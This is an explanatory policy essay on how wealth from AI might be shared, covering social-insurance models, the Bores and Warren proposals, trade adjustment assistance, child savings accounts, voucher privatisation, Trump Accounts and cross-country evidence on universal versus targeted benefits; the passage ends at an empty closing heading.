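Many voters who would never qualify for poverty benefits can imagine losing their job. Moene and Wallerstein model that fear in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution*. In their model, some people never work, a large group of wage earners may lose their jobs, and a well-paid minority never will. Everyone with earnings pays the same tax rate. If benefits go only to people without earnings, wage earners pay in while working and collect when out of work.

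Let *a* be the yearly rate at which wage earners lose their jobs, *b* the rate at which jobless ones find new work, and *r* the rate at which people discount the future. When an employed wage earner decides how to vote, the weight they give to life without a job is

*a* / (*a* + *b* + *r*).

With *a* at 2 per cent, *b* at 50 per cent and *r* at 5 per cent, the weight is 3.5 per cent. If AI triples the rate of job loss and halves the rate at which people find new jobs, the weight rises to about 17 per cent.

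An example with invented incomes shows how this could affect the vote. Suppose 10 per cent of people never work, 70 per cent are wage earners on 40 and 20 per cent are high earners on 100. Also suppose that taxes waste nothing and voters are fairly averse to risk (a coefficient of 2 on the scale economists use). In the calm labour market, employed wage earners want a tax of about 6 per cent, enough to give people without earnings 58 per cent of a wage earner's take-home pay. In the AI labour market, they want a tax of about 17 per cent and a benefit worth 95 per cent of take-home pay, even though nearly twice as many people need support.

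Moene and Wallerstein assume that high earners face no risk, so those voters want no tax for this purpose. AI could change that, because it may threaten lawyers and programmers as much as warehouse staff. If the high earners in the example face the same risk as everyone else, they want a tax of about 27 per cent, more than the 19 per cent that wage earners now prefer, because they have more to lose and can afford more cover. Real high earners would want less, since they can also save or buy private insurance, which the example leaves out.

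AI might also lower middle-class pay, which would have the opposite effect. In the model, wage earners whose pay falls while the national average stays the same vote for less insurance, because poorer people buy less of it. If their wage drops from 40 to 30 in the AI labour market, with the well-paid minority still safe, the tax they want falls from 17 to 15 per cent. Moene and Wallerstein tested this part of the theory on 18 rich countries from 1980 to 1995 and found that countries with more unequal pay spent less on insurance against lost income, such as sickness and unemployment benefits. They did not test the effect of rising fear, which matters more here.

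Moene and Wallerstein (2001) also offer a reply for universalists. *Targeting and political support for welfare spending* found that very narrow targeting can leave most voters with so little chance of receiving the benefit that they would rather abolish it, even if it costs almost nothing. Concern for others weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

Fear can also pass. If the job market settles, the wage earners in the example go back to wanting a 6 per cent tax, even though people who lost their careers in the upheaval may still be living on the benefit.

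### The Bores and Warren plans

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April 2026. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes Bores comparing it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

The plan Bores describes in *AI Is Moving Fast* would start paying out only if there were a sustained fall in the share of people in the labour force, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. The money would go to direct payments, training and public oversight of AI. Bores doesn't mention requiring individuals to show that they have lost a job, so the plan seems to be targeted by economic conditions but universal once those conditions are met.

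Some of the money would come from a tax on tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models. Fortune (2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the firm was willing to pay 10 per cent. Bores would also have the government take warrants in AI companies, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a share now trades at $100, a warrant to buy it at $300 is worth nothing when exercised unless the price passes $300, but brings in $200 if the price reaches $500. The company would therefore make the commitment while it still seemed unlikely to cost much.

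The triggers are meant to keep politicians from deciding when to pay. However, Bores gives no figures for them, and somebody would have to decide how much productivity growth was "AI-driven". Until a trigger is met, the dividend would have no recipients to defend it. If the token tax began earlier, AI companies would be paying it for years before anyone received a dividend. Political groups with AI money have already spent heavily against Bores.

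In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, calls for a tax on the energy that data centres use, a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations. She would use some of the revenue to strengthen unemployment insurance, but she also wants universal health care, free education and a jobs guarantee. Support for displaced workers would compete with these much larger programmes for the same money.

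An AI tax may also raise less than either politician hopes. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that an AI tax high enough to discourage use shrinks its own base, and that a tax on computing power brings in less as training becomes more efficient. They would rather tax income from capital in general.

### Proving that AI took the job

*Resilient by Design* proposes something closer to individual insurance. Its AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and insurance against lower wages, alongside a small universal dividend. Administering the insurance would require deciding which workers AI had displaced.

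Suppose an insurer buys AI software to draft claims decisions and goes from 200 clerks to 120 in two years. Thirty clerks resign and the company doesn't replace them. Twenty lose their jobs when a big client moves to a rival that uses the same software. Management lays off the remaining 30 and blames interest rates. AI may have played a part in all 80 departures, but few of the clerks could prove it, and the graduates the insurer would otherwise have hired don't appear in any record.

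The United States adopted a similar test in 1962, when Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to support and retrain people who lost their jobs to imports. At first, workers had to show that tariff cuts were the main cause of the imports and that the imports were the main cause of the layoffs, and nobody qualified until 1969. In 1974 Congress relaxed the rule to require only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Costs then soared as car factories laid people off, and in 1981 Congress cut the programme sharply.

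Groups of workers, their unions or their employers petitioned the Department of Labor, where investigators looked for evidence of import competition. Benjamin Hyman found in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) that some investigators approved petitions more readily than others. Hyman used those differences to compare similar workers, and found that those who got help earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. But many people never got into the programme. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that in places exposed to Chinese imports, disability benefits rose by far more than trade assistance.

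Customs officials count imports, but there is no comparable record of software replacing clerks. Employers can also influence the evidence that does exist. A company might attribute layoffs to AI to impress investors, or deny any connection if admitting it would raise its taxes.

In July 2021 the trade programme went back to older, narrower rules, which excluded most service workers. On 1 July 2022 the Department of Labor lost its authority to approve new petitions. Workers already approved kept their benefits, but three years later Congress had still not renewed the programme.

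The causal test is only part of the reason. For decades Congress had paired trade assistance with the president's authority to negotiate trade deals on a fast track, so supporters of each had a reason to vote for both. That bargain ended when the fast-track authority expired in July 2021. The House included a renewal of trade assistance in a 2022 bill on competition with China, but the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, left it out. The programme had lasted 60 years, so a difficult test of proof need not end a benefit quickly. But because the test let in so few people, the programme had too few defenders once supporters of fast-track authority no longer had that reason to vote for it.

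Ordinary unemployment insurance, which Warren would strengthen, avoids the problem because claimants don't have to show why their job disappeared. But Greenstein reports that many states have shortened the benefit or made it harder to get. In July 2021, according to City Journal, 52 per cent of Americans wanted to end the extra $300 a week for unemployed people immediately. Greenstein also notes that legislators have long argued for cuts so that people will look for work. That argument would be harder to make if AI left few jobs, but politicians could keep making it as long as employers were advertising some.

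## The case that the form of the claim matters more than its breadth

Workers who already had Trade Adjustment Assistance when approvals stopped in July 2022 kept it, while people who lost their jobs to imports a month later could not get it. The two groups had much the same need, but the first already held a claim.

The third view is that how long a commitment lasts depends more on the form of the claim than on how many people hold it. The weakest claim is to money that a legislature must approve each year, because the money stops if the legislature does nothing. An earned right, such as a pension based on past contributions, is harder to withdraw because people believe they have paid for it. Property is the strongest claim because a government has to take it from a named owner, who can usually sue.

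The same fund can give people either the weakest kind of claim or the strongest. Senator Sanders's bill would let Congress decide whether its $7 trillion fund paid anyone anything. If the government instead divided the fund's shares equally among all Americans, each would own about $20,000 worth. A 5 per cent return would still give each person about $1,000 a year, but a later Congress that wanted the money would have to take it from every household.

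Dividing the shares would also make the benefit less universal over time. After 20 years at current birth rates, roughly a fifth of the population would have been born too late to receive any. The government could hold some shares back for newborns, but politicians would then control those shares, as they would have controlled the fund.

### Epoch AI's ordering by control over capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, compare ways of sharing wealth after artificial general intelligence, in which they include robots able to do physical work. They order the options by how much control people get over the capital that produces the income:

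1. **Philanthropic giving.** Owners give if they choose to, and recipients control nothing. AI founders' pledges to give away their fortunes belong here.
2. **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash. Citizens have only their votes, which they use to choose the people who tax and regulate companies.
3. **A public fund.** The state owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad.
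4. **Universal basic capital.** People own shares or other assets themselves and receive the dividends without going through the state.

The case against relying on basic income is that it leaves citizens dependent on a government that may no longer need them. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because owners needed healthy, literate workers, and those workers could strike. If robots do all the work, strikes would threaten nobody, and the state may lose its reason to keep paying.

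Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour is not highly valued, especially the old. They also argue that taxpayers hold each other to the arrangement, since any rich person who cheats can expect courts funded by the others' taxes to force them to pay.

Pensioners are an imperfect precedent, though, because they vote in large numbers and most of them once worked. Younger taxpayers also expect to grow old themselves, whereas a billionaire who owns robots does not expect to become unemployed.

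But property also depends on the state. Sanders's bill would halve existing shareholders' stakes in the largest AI companies through an ordinary law, and if the courts allowed that, a later Congress might do the same to citizens' shares. Ownership therefore protects people better from a government that neglects them than from one that wants to take their property. Trammell and Ho carry this reasoning to an extreme in a fifth option, which they admit might sound cartoonish, where each citizen would have a switch that could shut down some of the machines.

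A government could also pay cash and let people buy their own shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital instead. People might save too little of the cash, widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a state might manage investments more cheaply than millions of individuals could.

### Why Roosevelt taxed wages

Trammell and Ho's ordering leaves out earned rights, which have the most famous political defence. The Social Security Act of 1935 financed pensions with a tax on wages, which reduced workers' take-home pay during a depression. In 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, suggested to President Franklin Roosevelt that the tax had been a mistake. According to Gulick's note of the conversation, Roosevelt agreed about the economics but said the taxes were "politics all the way through". He said the contributions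 gave workers a legal, moral and political right to their pensions, so "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

The legal right turned out to be weak. The 1935 Act let Congress change or repeal any part of it. Nestor had worked for 19 years in jobs covered by the programme when the government deported him for past membership of the Communist Party. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop his pension, holding that contributing to Social Security does not give a worker a property right in the pension.

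The political right to benefits has been much stronger. Congress originally planned to build up a large common reserve from payroll taxes. The Hoover Institution recounts that business groups feared the government would invest it in private companies and gain power over them. Congress restricted the reserve to government securities, and within four years it had largely dropped the plan and moved towards paying pensions out of current taxes. The Hoover Institution takes this as a warning about how governments treat public funds. But the 1939 law that made the change also expanded people's individual claims by adding benefits for wives, widows and children and bringing forward the first monthly pensions.

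It would be hard to give an AI dividend this protection, because nobody pays into it. Even if everyone's knowledge helped to build AI, no office records what each person added. Requiring contributions also narrows coverage. The 1935 Act left out farm and domestic workers, and a contributory AI benefit would leave out school-leavers who never found steady work because of AI.

### Britain's Child Trust Fund

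Britain's Labour government tried giving property to nearly everyone in an age group. The Child Trust Fund opened in 2005 and gave £250 to each child born from September 2002 whose family received child benefit, as nearly every family then did. Children in poorer families got £500. The government promised a second payment at age seven. The money belonged to the child, and with rare exceptions nobody could withdraw it until the child turned 18.

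A coalition government took office in May 2010 and announced the end of the payments within two weeks. It opened no accounts for children born after 2 January 2011. About six million children kept their accounts, and ministers did not try to recover the money in them, which the children owned. However, most of those children lost the second payment, which the government had only promised to make when they turned seven. Only children who reached that age before August 2010 received it.

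Britain closed the Child Trust Fund after only five years, despite its near-universal coverage, saving about half a billion pounds a year. The oldest account holders were seven, and no one could spend the money until 2020. Many of the children who stood to lose most had not been born. No British family lived on the fund the way older Americans lived on the pension they had fought for.

The accounts still exist for the children who already had them, but children born later don't get one. A government that gave out AI shares every year could similarly stop issuing new ones without affecting existing shares.

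### Vouchers in Russia and the Czech Republic

Unlike children with trust funds, Russians could sell their privatisation vouchers at once. From October 1992 the Russian government offered each citizen, for a small fee, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state companies. About 144 million of the country's 148 million people collected one, so coverage was nearly universal.

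Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, and many people who needed cash more than shares sold their vouchers, usually for less than $25. Others handed them to investment funds, many of which failed or disappeared. Company managers knew more about what the firms were worth, and the rules let managers and workers together buy a 51 per cent stake cheaply before outsiders could bid. By the time the vouchers expired in mid-1994, these insiders held roughly two-thirds of the shares in privatised companies. Managers then bought many of the workers' shares.

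In 1995 the Russian government gave banks controlling stakes in some of the most valuable oil and metals companies as security for loans, in deals known as loans for shares. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005) that 22 owners controlled about two-fifths of the industry covered by a 2003 survey. Much of that concentration came from the later deals, which bypassed the vouchers.

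Control became concentrated even faster in Czechoslovakia, where most people did not sell. In 1992 adults could buy a book of points for about a week's wages and use the points to bid for shares in nearly 1,500 companies. Few could judge so many companies, so many turned to investment funds that advertised heavily. One group, Harvard Capital and Consulting, unrelated to the university, promised to pay back ten times the price of the book after a year. Funds collected more than 70 per cent of the points before the bidding started. Banks ran many of the largest funds, and the state still owned much of the banks. After the country split in 1993, weak protection for small shareholders let some Czech managers move assets out of the companies they ran, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling".

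Neither government took the vouchers back, so in a narrow sense both kept their promises. Ownership protected people from the government, but not from inflation, better-informed buyers or the managers of their own funds. For universal basic capital, the rules on selling and on managers' duties may therefore matter as much as the initial gift. Trammell and Ho note that such schemes could restrict sales. That would have helped Russians who sold early, but not Czechs who kept their stakes in a fund that its managers emptied.

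### Who gets what from Trump Accounts

The United States now has its own experiment with ownership in the Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours using them to hold any government stake in AI companies. *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that the government has opened an account for every eligible child under 18 with a valid Social Security number, nearly 70 million in all.

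The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025) calls the money "private property", which a guardian controls until the child is 18. The standard investment is a broad fund of American shares. Because families can add up to $5,000 a year, the accounts are spread far more evenly than the money in them. If the fund grows by 7 per cent a year, a $1,000 deposit at birth becomes about $3,400 by age 18, or about $173,000 if the family also adds $5,000 every year. Better-off families may defend the tax advantages more fiercely than the government's deposit.

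The deposits come from several sources, each with its own rules.

| Source | Who qualifies | Amount | Must a parent claim the account first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | US citizens born from 2025 to 2028 | $1,000, once | Yes |
| Michael and Susan Dell | 25 million children aged 10 and under, in areas below an income limit, who were born too early for the federal money | $250, once | No |
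| SpaceX and Elon Musk | "Currently active" accounts | One share from each, worth about $255 together in late November 2026 | Unclear |
| Invest America Fund | Children in the poorest ZIP codes (American postcodes) | Not yet announced | No, if the usual rule for charitable gifts applies |

The Dells' $6.25 billion gift goes to children in ZIP codes with a median income below $150,000. The national median household income was about $84,000 in 2024, so the limit excludes only the richest areas. Because it applies to the area's income and not the family's, a wealthy family in an ordinary suburb qualifies, while a cleaner's family in an expensive one does not. The law lets outside donors choose recipients by geography, and the Dells thought ZIP codes were the clearest way to reach the children who would benefit most, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

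On 25 November, SpaceX (2026) pledged one newly issued share to "every currently active Trump Account", and Musk, its chief executive, promised to match it. Lin (2026) reports in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* that the company has not explained whether unclaimed accounts count. Two shares for each of 70 million accounts would be worth nearly $18 billion at that day's price, but the total would be about $1.8 billion if only a tenth of the accounts qualify.

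These shares would be property, but they would give children almost no control. Lin calculates that 70 million new shares would reduce existing holders' voting power by only about 0.1 per cent, because insiders' shares carry ten votes each. Musk would keep about 82 per cent of the votes.

Families generally cannot sell donated shares for five years, or until the account's childhood period ends if that comes first. The rule prevents the kind of quick sales that left Russians without shares, but it also ties children to a single company. Brady (2026) points out in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* that parents cannot sell if things go wrong. SpaceX shares fell by 14 per cent between Musk's first promise in October and the November pledge.

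Musk has also said that he will give every child another share each year, without explaining how. In Trammell and Ho's ordering, a share already in an account ranks near the top, while a share promised for next year ranks at the bottom with other philanthropy. In its announcement, SpaceX warns investors not to place "undue reliance" on its statements about future contributions.

Donors who cannot afford a gift to a whole state will soon be able to pool their money. The Invest America Fund, due to open in December, will combine cash gifts, including those under $100, for children in the poorest ZIP codes, according to *特朗普账户将推出“投资美国基金”，允许捐赠者汇集资金* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The organisers have not published the list of areas or the size of the payments. William Elliott, who studies children's savings accounts at the University of Michigan, considers ZIP codes a flawed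 measure of a child's need but thinks the fund is a step in the right direction.

### How a claim step narrows a universal right

Almost every American child now has an account, but a parent has to claim it before the government will deposit the $1,000. To do so, the parent has to download an app, prove their identity and relationship to the child, and accept the terms. About 1.7 million children had received the $1,000 after five months, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026).

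Michael Dell said in late November that more than 90 per cent of the accounts his gift was meant for were unclaimed (Marsden, 2026, *Michael Dell Says Over 90% of 25M Trump Accounts He Funded Are Unclaimed*). This does not mean that the children have lost the money, because charitable gifts can go into unclaimed accounts. The White House counts nearly $9 billion in 27 million accounts, far more accounts than parents have claimed, so most of the Dells' money has probably arrived already. The federal $1,000, however, does not go into unclaimed accounts.

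Primack (2026), in *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, blames the slow take-up on the president's name, the effort of signing up and ignorance of the scheme. The Treasury does not seem to have paid for any advertising. Williams (2026), in *Trump Accounts Go Unclaimed Amid Political Distrust*, reports a July survey of 1,075 parents with household incomes between $30,000 and $80,000. In it, 32 per cent said Trump's name made them less interested, 39 per cent said it made them more interested, and 27 per cent worried about the effect on their taxes or other benefits. That worry is likely to put off poorer parents most, since they have more benefits to lose. Families that include people without legal immigration status may not want to give the government their details.

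Suppose richer parents have half of the eligible babies and claim for 40 per cent of them, while poorer parents have the other half and claim for only 10 per cent. Overall take-up would be 25 per cent, about the real figure, and the richer half would get 80 per cent of the money, even though the benefit would still be universal in law.

Those two rates are invented, and the real gap could be much smaller. Almazora (2026), in *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups*, reported warnings before the July launch that lower-income families could be falling behind. Leslie Lenkowsky, a philanthropy expert at Indiana University, also thinks claims may be lowest in poor areas. The Dell figure does not settle the question, because the children it covers are older than those eligible for the federal money and their parents can claim only $250, not $1,000.

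If SpaceX decides that "active" means claimed, only the families that have already received the federal money will get the shares.

Children in Britain could receive a Child Trust Fund payment even if their parents did nothing, but they had to claim the account themselves once they turned 18. Parents received a voucher to open an account, and if they had not used it within a year, the tax authority opened one for the child. It did this for more than a quarter of the children. In 2024 it was still trying to reach about 670,000 young adults who had not claimed their accounts, which held around £2,200 on average.

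Take-up in America may rise soon. Primack reports that parents claimed nearly a million accounts over the Thanksgiving weekend, largely because of the SpaceX pledges, and that most big tax-filing services will offer the option next spring. The accounts are permanent, but the $1,000 federal deposit for newborns stops at the end of 2028 unless Congress renews it. If Congress lets it lapse, existing balances will be safe, but children born from 2029 onwards, whose parents have no account to defend, will lose out.

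## Do broader programmes win larger budgets?

If the argument for universal benefits is right, countries that aim their benefits narrowly at the poor should end up with smaller welfare budgets and less redistribution. Korpi and Palme found that pattern in 11 rich democracies around 1985. Researchers who have since looked for it in more countries and later years have reached different answers, partly because they measure targeting differently.

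### Measuring who gets the money

Most of these studies use the concentration coefficient, which measures how a benefit is distributed among people ranked from poorest to richest. It is zero if everyone gets the same sum, negative if poorer people get more and positive if richer people get more. It is closely related to the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality.

For a country of five people, the formula is

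*C* = (2/5) × (*s*₁ + 2*s*₂ + 3*s*₃ + 4*s*₄ + 5*s*₅) − 6/5,

where *s*₁ is the poorest person's share of the money and *s*₅ is the richest person's. Suppose a means-tested benefit gives 70 per cent of its money to the poorest person and 30 per cent to the next. The bracket comes to 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so *C* is 0.52 − 1.2 = −0.68.

| Benefit | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest | *C* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
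| Equal dividend | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Means-tested benefit | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.68 |
| Flat pension, old people poor | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Flat pension, old people with savings | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Earnings-related benefit | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 0.34 |

Both flat pensions pay an equal sum to everyone over 65. The pension scores almost the same as the means-tested benefit where old people are poor, and the same as an equal dividend where they have savings. A country's score can therefore change because its pensioners have become richer, even if the law stays the same. Marx and colleagues prefer to call what the coefficient measures "pro-poorness", because "targeting" implies that somebody designed the result.

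The score also depends on which income researchers use to rank people. Someone who lives entirely on a state pension has no other income, so a ranking by income before benefits puts them at the bottom, even if the pension is large. *The Paradox of Redistribution in Time* (Garcia-Fuente, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a transfer makes the richest and poorest households swap places. Ranking households by their income before the transfer makes it look very generous to the poor, even though it leaves inequality unchanged.

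A country's overall coefficient is the average of its programmes' coefficients, weighted by spending. If 80 per cent of the money goes to pensions with a coefficient of 0.1 and 20 per cent to poor relief with a coefficient of −0.7, the average is −0.06. A country that pays everyone roughly the same amount would have a similar coefficient, although the politics of the two systems would be very different.

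### The pattern since 1985

These studies usually measure redistribution as the percentage by which taxes and benefits reduce the Gini coefficient. If they reduce it from 0.50 to 0.30, redistribution is 40 per cent. The calculation assumes that people would earn and save the same amounts without the welfare state, which is unlikely, especially for pensioners.

The original test used data from the Luxembourg Income Study, an archive that makes household surveys from different countries comparable. Korpi and Palme used surveys from 1982 to 1987 covering Australia, Canada, Finland, France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. They mostly compared two measures at a time. With only 11 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.6 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance, and one unusual country can change the result.

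The political scientist Lane Kenworthy repeated the analysis for later years with a slightly different set of countries, including Denmark but not France. The link had weakened by 1995 and was gone by 2000. Denmark had directed more of its money to the poor without redistributing less. American benefits had become broader as the pension system matured, but redistribution had not increased much.

Marx and colleagues extended the comparison to 25 countries in the mid-2000s. The original pattern, in which countries with higher coefficients redistributed much more, did not hold. The correlation was 0.06 for all 25 countries and 0.11 for the original 11. Denmark, Britain and Australia had the most pro-poor benefits, but Denmark reduced inequality far more than the other two. The new countries included Italy, Spain and Greece, which neither concentrated benefits on the poor nor redistributed much.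 The 1985 sample had no country like them.

Marx and colleagues then separated means-tested aid from other benefits in the 18 countries where they could. Countries that aimed this aid more tightly at the poor tended to redistribute more overall (a correlation of −0.33), but there was no such link for other benefits. They conclude that means-tested programmes are essential to the most redistributive welfare states. They may be right, but a correlation of this size among 18 countries could easily be due to chance. They also suggest another explanation, that governments good at getting aid to the right people may be good at redistribution generally.

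The same data give the universal case more support on budgets. Countries where means-tested aid made up a large share of all benefits, such as the United States, Australia, Ireland and Britain, tended to spend less on benefits in total.

### Measuring breadth by the rules

A country's benefits can be neither universal nor targeted at the poor, for example if most of the money goes to civil servants' pensions. Brady and Bostic (2015), in *Paradoxes of Social Policy*, therefore measured universalism and targeting separately. They counted a country as more universal if benefits, coverage and eligibility were more alike across its population, and as more targeted if its benefits went disproportionately to low-income households. They compared 20 rich democracies, then a group of 37 countries that included those 20.

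More universal countries had larger welfare budgets, which Brady and Bostic measured by the share of household income that came from benefits. But more targeted countries did not have smaller budgets, and if anything theirs were larger too. The reason is fairly clear in some developing countries, where governments used to spend little, mostly on better-off people, so bringing in the poor increased both targeting and spending. That doesn't explain why the same pattern appeared among the rich democracies.

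Jacques and Noël (2018) built an index of universalism from two figures, the share of cash benefits that depend on income and the private share of all social spending. A country scores as more universal when both are low. Among 20 rich countries between 2000 and 2011, the more universal ones had larger public social budgets. They also reduced poverty more, but that link disappeared once Jacques and Noël accounted for spending. This fits the idea that broader programmes help the poor by enlarging the budget.

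One reason for building the index was that the concentration coefficient makes the United States look more universal than Denmark or Sweden. A follow-up, Jacques and Noël's *Targeting within Universalism* (2018), compared the two measures for 21 rich democracies in the mid-2000s.

| Correlation with | Universalism index | Concentration coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Redistribution | 0.53 | −0.07 |
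| Poverty reduction | 0.61 | −0.03 |

The index correlated even more strongly with social spending, at 0.75. That figure probably overstates the link, because spending is partly built into the index. If a country's public programmes cost 20 per cent of national income and its private ones 5 per cent, the private share is a fifth. If the government then doubles every public benefit without changing who qualifies, the private share falls to a ninth and the country scores as more universal.

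Jacques and Noël also sorted the 21 countries by whether they reduced poverty more than the median country. Eight of the 13 universal countries did, compared with one of the other eight, the Netherlands. But spending on cash benefits for working-age people was more closely related to poverty reduction. Eight of the nine countries that spent heavily on these benefits beat the median, compared with one of the other 12. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain all counted as universal but spent heavily on pensions and much less on younger adults, and none of them beat the median.

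Most of an AI dividend would go to people below pension age. On this evidence, the size of their payments would affect poverty more than whether rich people also received the dividend.

### Following the same countries over time

Comparing countries in a single year is a weak test of Korpi and Palme's theory, which concerns what happens politically after a country adopts a certain kind of programme. Following each country for several decades gives better evidence.

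Garcia-Fuente analysed 479 surveys from 53 countries, covering 1967 to 2018. In countries whose benefits had gone mainly to the poor, redistribution increased as better-off people came to receive a larger share. In Britain, the poorest fifth received 37 per cent of benefit money in 1974 and 16 per cent in 2018. Over the same period, the amount by which benefits reduced inequality rose from 7 to 18 points on a Gini scale of 0 to 100. This required much more spending, since the budget had to become 2.3 times as large just for the poorest fifth to receive the same amount.

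In countries where benefits went mainly to the rich, by contrast, redistribution rose as benefits became more pro-poor. In Mexico, the poorest fifth's share of benefits rose from under 2 per cent in 1984 to 10 per cent in 2018, and redistribution rose too, though only from 0.1 to 2.2 points. The relationship reversed at a concentration coefficient of about −0.15. Making benefits less pro-poor went with more redistribution below that value and less above it.

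Garcia-Fuente's explanation is that the order in which groups join a programme matters. When a programme for the poor expands, it reaches people who already pay taxes for it, so fewer taxpayers feel that they lose from it. If a programme starts with well-off insiders, they have to pay for the poorer people who join next or share with them. If that is right, an AI benefit that began with displaced workers could grow more easily than one that began with well-paid employees. Garcia-Fuente does not claim to have shown that breadth caused the larger budgets, and Denmark increased redistribution while targeting the poor more closely.

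Coady (2023), in *In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution*, treats redistribution as the product of two numbers:

redistribution = budget × progressivity.

The budget is government benefits as a share of total household income. Progressivity measures how much good an average euro of benefits does, counting a euro as worth more if it goes to someone poorer. In Coady's main version, a euro counts as 2 if the recipient has half the average income, and as 0.5 if they have twice the average.

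Suppose a country pays out 20 per cent of income with a progressivity of 1.2, so redistribution, the product of the two, is 24. If tighter targeting raises progressivity to 1.5 and the budget stays the same, redistribution rises to 30. Redistribution would fall below its original level only if the budget fell below 16 per cent, a cut of more than a fifth. The paradox therefore requires targeting to shrink the budget enough to outweigh the gain in progressivity.

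Coady tested this on up to 25 high-income countries at six points between 1980 and 2016. Countries with more progressive benefits had smaller budgets, and the difference was large enough that they redistributed less on the main measure. This result came from social insurance, which is mostly pensions. Coady found little support for this pattern in social assistance, which includes universal child benefits as well as means-tested aid.

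The pension result suggests that pensions closely tied to past earnings get larger budgets than flatter ones, as Korpi and Palme argued, which is a problem for supporters of a flat AI dividend. But the evidence for this link comes from differences between countries. When Coady followed each country over time, the link disappeared for social insurance, although it remained for all benefits taken together.

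The answer also changes if the measure is transfers to the poorest fifth of people. Countries with more progressive benefits transferred at least as large a share of national income to this group as other countries did. But as benefits within a country became more progressive over time, the poorest fifth tended to receive less.

### Which steps of the argument hold up

Korpi and Palme's argument is a chain, and researchers have since tested most of its links separately.

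| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Broad benefits make the middle class side with lower-paid workers | Weak: class divisions over welfare look much the same in broad and targeted systems |
| Public support produces larger budgets | Disputed |
| Broader systems have larger budgets | Mostly supported, in comparisons between countries |
| Larger budgets reduce poverty and inequality | Strong |
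| Good public benefits keep out private ones, which are more unequal | Few tests, with mixed results |

Korpi and Palme did not test the first two steps. People in countries with less targeting tend to favour redistribution more, but alliances between classes don't seem to be the reason. The reason may instead be that broad programmes have more recipients in every class, or that they cause fewer arguments about who deserves help.

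The sociologists Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza found that governments spend more where the public wants more redistribution. Kenworthy reran their analysis and found no such link within countries over time. He also pointed out that people may favour generous programmes because they already have them.

Australia is an exception to the fourth step. Peter Whiteford, who compared rich countries in the mid-2000s, found that Australia spent about half as much as France and reduced inequality by the same amount. Good targeting can make up for a smaller budget, although the countries that reduced inequality most, such as Sweden, Denmark and Belgium, had large budgets.

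Means-testing a state pension may also lead some people to save less privately, because their savings can reduce the pension they receive. This would be the opposite of the effect Korpi and Palme expected. Several English-speaking countries have expanded broader pension schemes since the 1990s, partly to avoid this problem.

### Why breadth and generosity might go together anyway

A correlation between targeting and small budgets could mean that small budgets lead to targeting, since a government that wants to save money has a reason to stop paying people who can manage without it. Coady notes that Denmark and Finland cut social assistance substantially after 1990, partly by making more of it means-tested. Italy, Spain, the Czech Republic and Lithuania raised spending while the means-tested share fell, often to reach more low-income households. Both kinds of change produce the same correlation,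 but the Nordic countries often increased targeting in order to save money.

Strong unions and left-wing parties may explain why some countries have both broad programmes and large budgets. Korpi was himself a leading advocate of power resources theory, which holds that welfare states grew where workers organised to demand them. About two-thirds of Swedish employees belong to a union, compared with roughly a tenth in the United States. If strong unions won Sweden both its broad programmes and its large budget, another country could copy the programmes and still not get the budget.

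Garcia-Fuente doubts that workers' victories over the rich fully explain the growth of welfare states. If they did, the rich should have received a shrinking share of benefits as welfare states grew, and in most countries they did not. Budgets grew mainly because better-off people received more. This looks more like a bargain than a victory for workers, though strong unions may have negotiated it.

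### Large budgets can still shrink

There is much stronger evidence that bigger budgets reduce poverty than that making a programme universal will increase its budget. Broad systems tend to spend more, but nobody has separated the effect of breadth from those of wealth, unions and public support for equality. The studies also mostly cover benefits funded by taxes or contributions, where voters decide how much of their own money to put in, whereas the size of an AI fund would depend largely on share prices and how much companies pay into it.

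Large budgets do not always last, either. In the late 1980s Finland spent about 10 per cent of total income on social assistance, among the highest in the rich world. The budget then shrank sharply, and the cuts fell disproportionately on benefits that were not means-tested. At first redistribution rose, because a larger share of the remaining money went to the poor. But between 1995 and 2010 the welfare gain that Coady attributes to these benefits dropped from 17.5 to 11 per cent. The Finnish survey in Korpi and Palme's data dates from 1987, just before the budget peaked.

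## Do voters want AI wealth spread widely or aimed at need?

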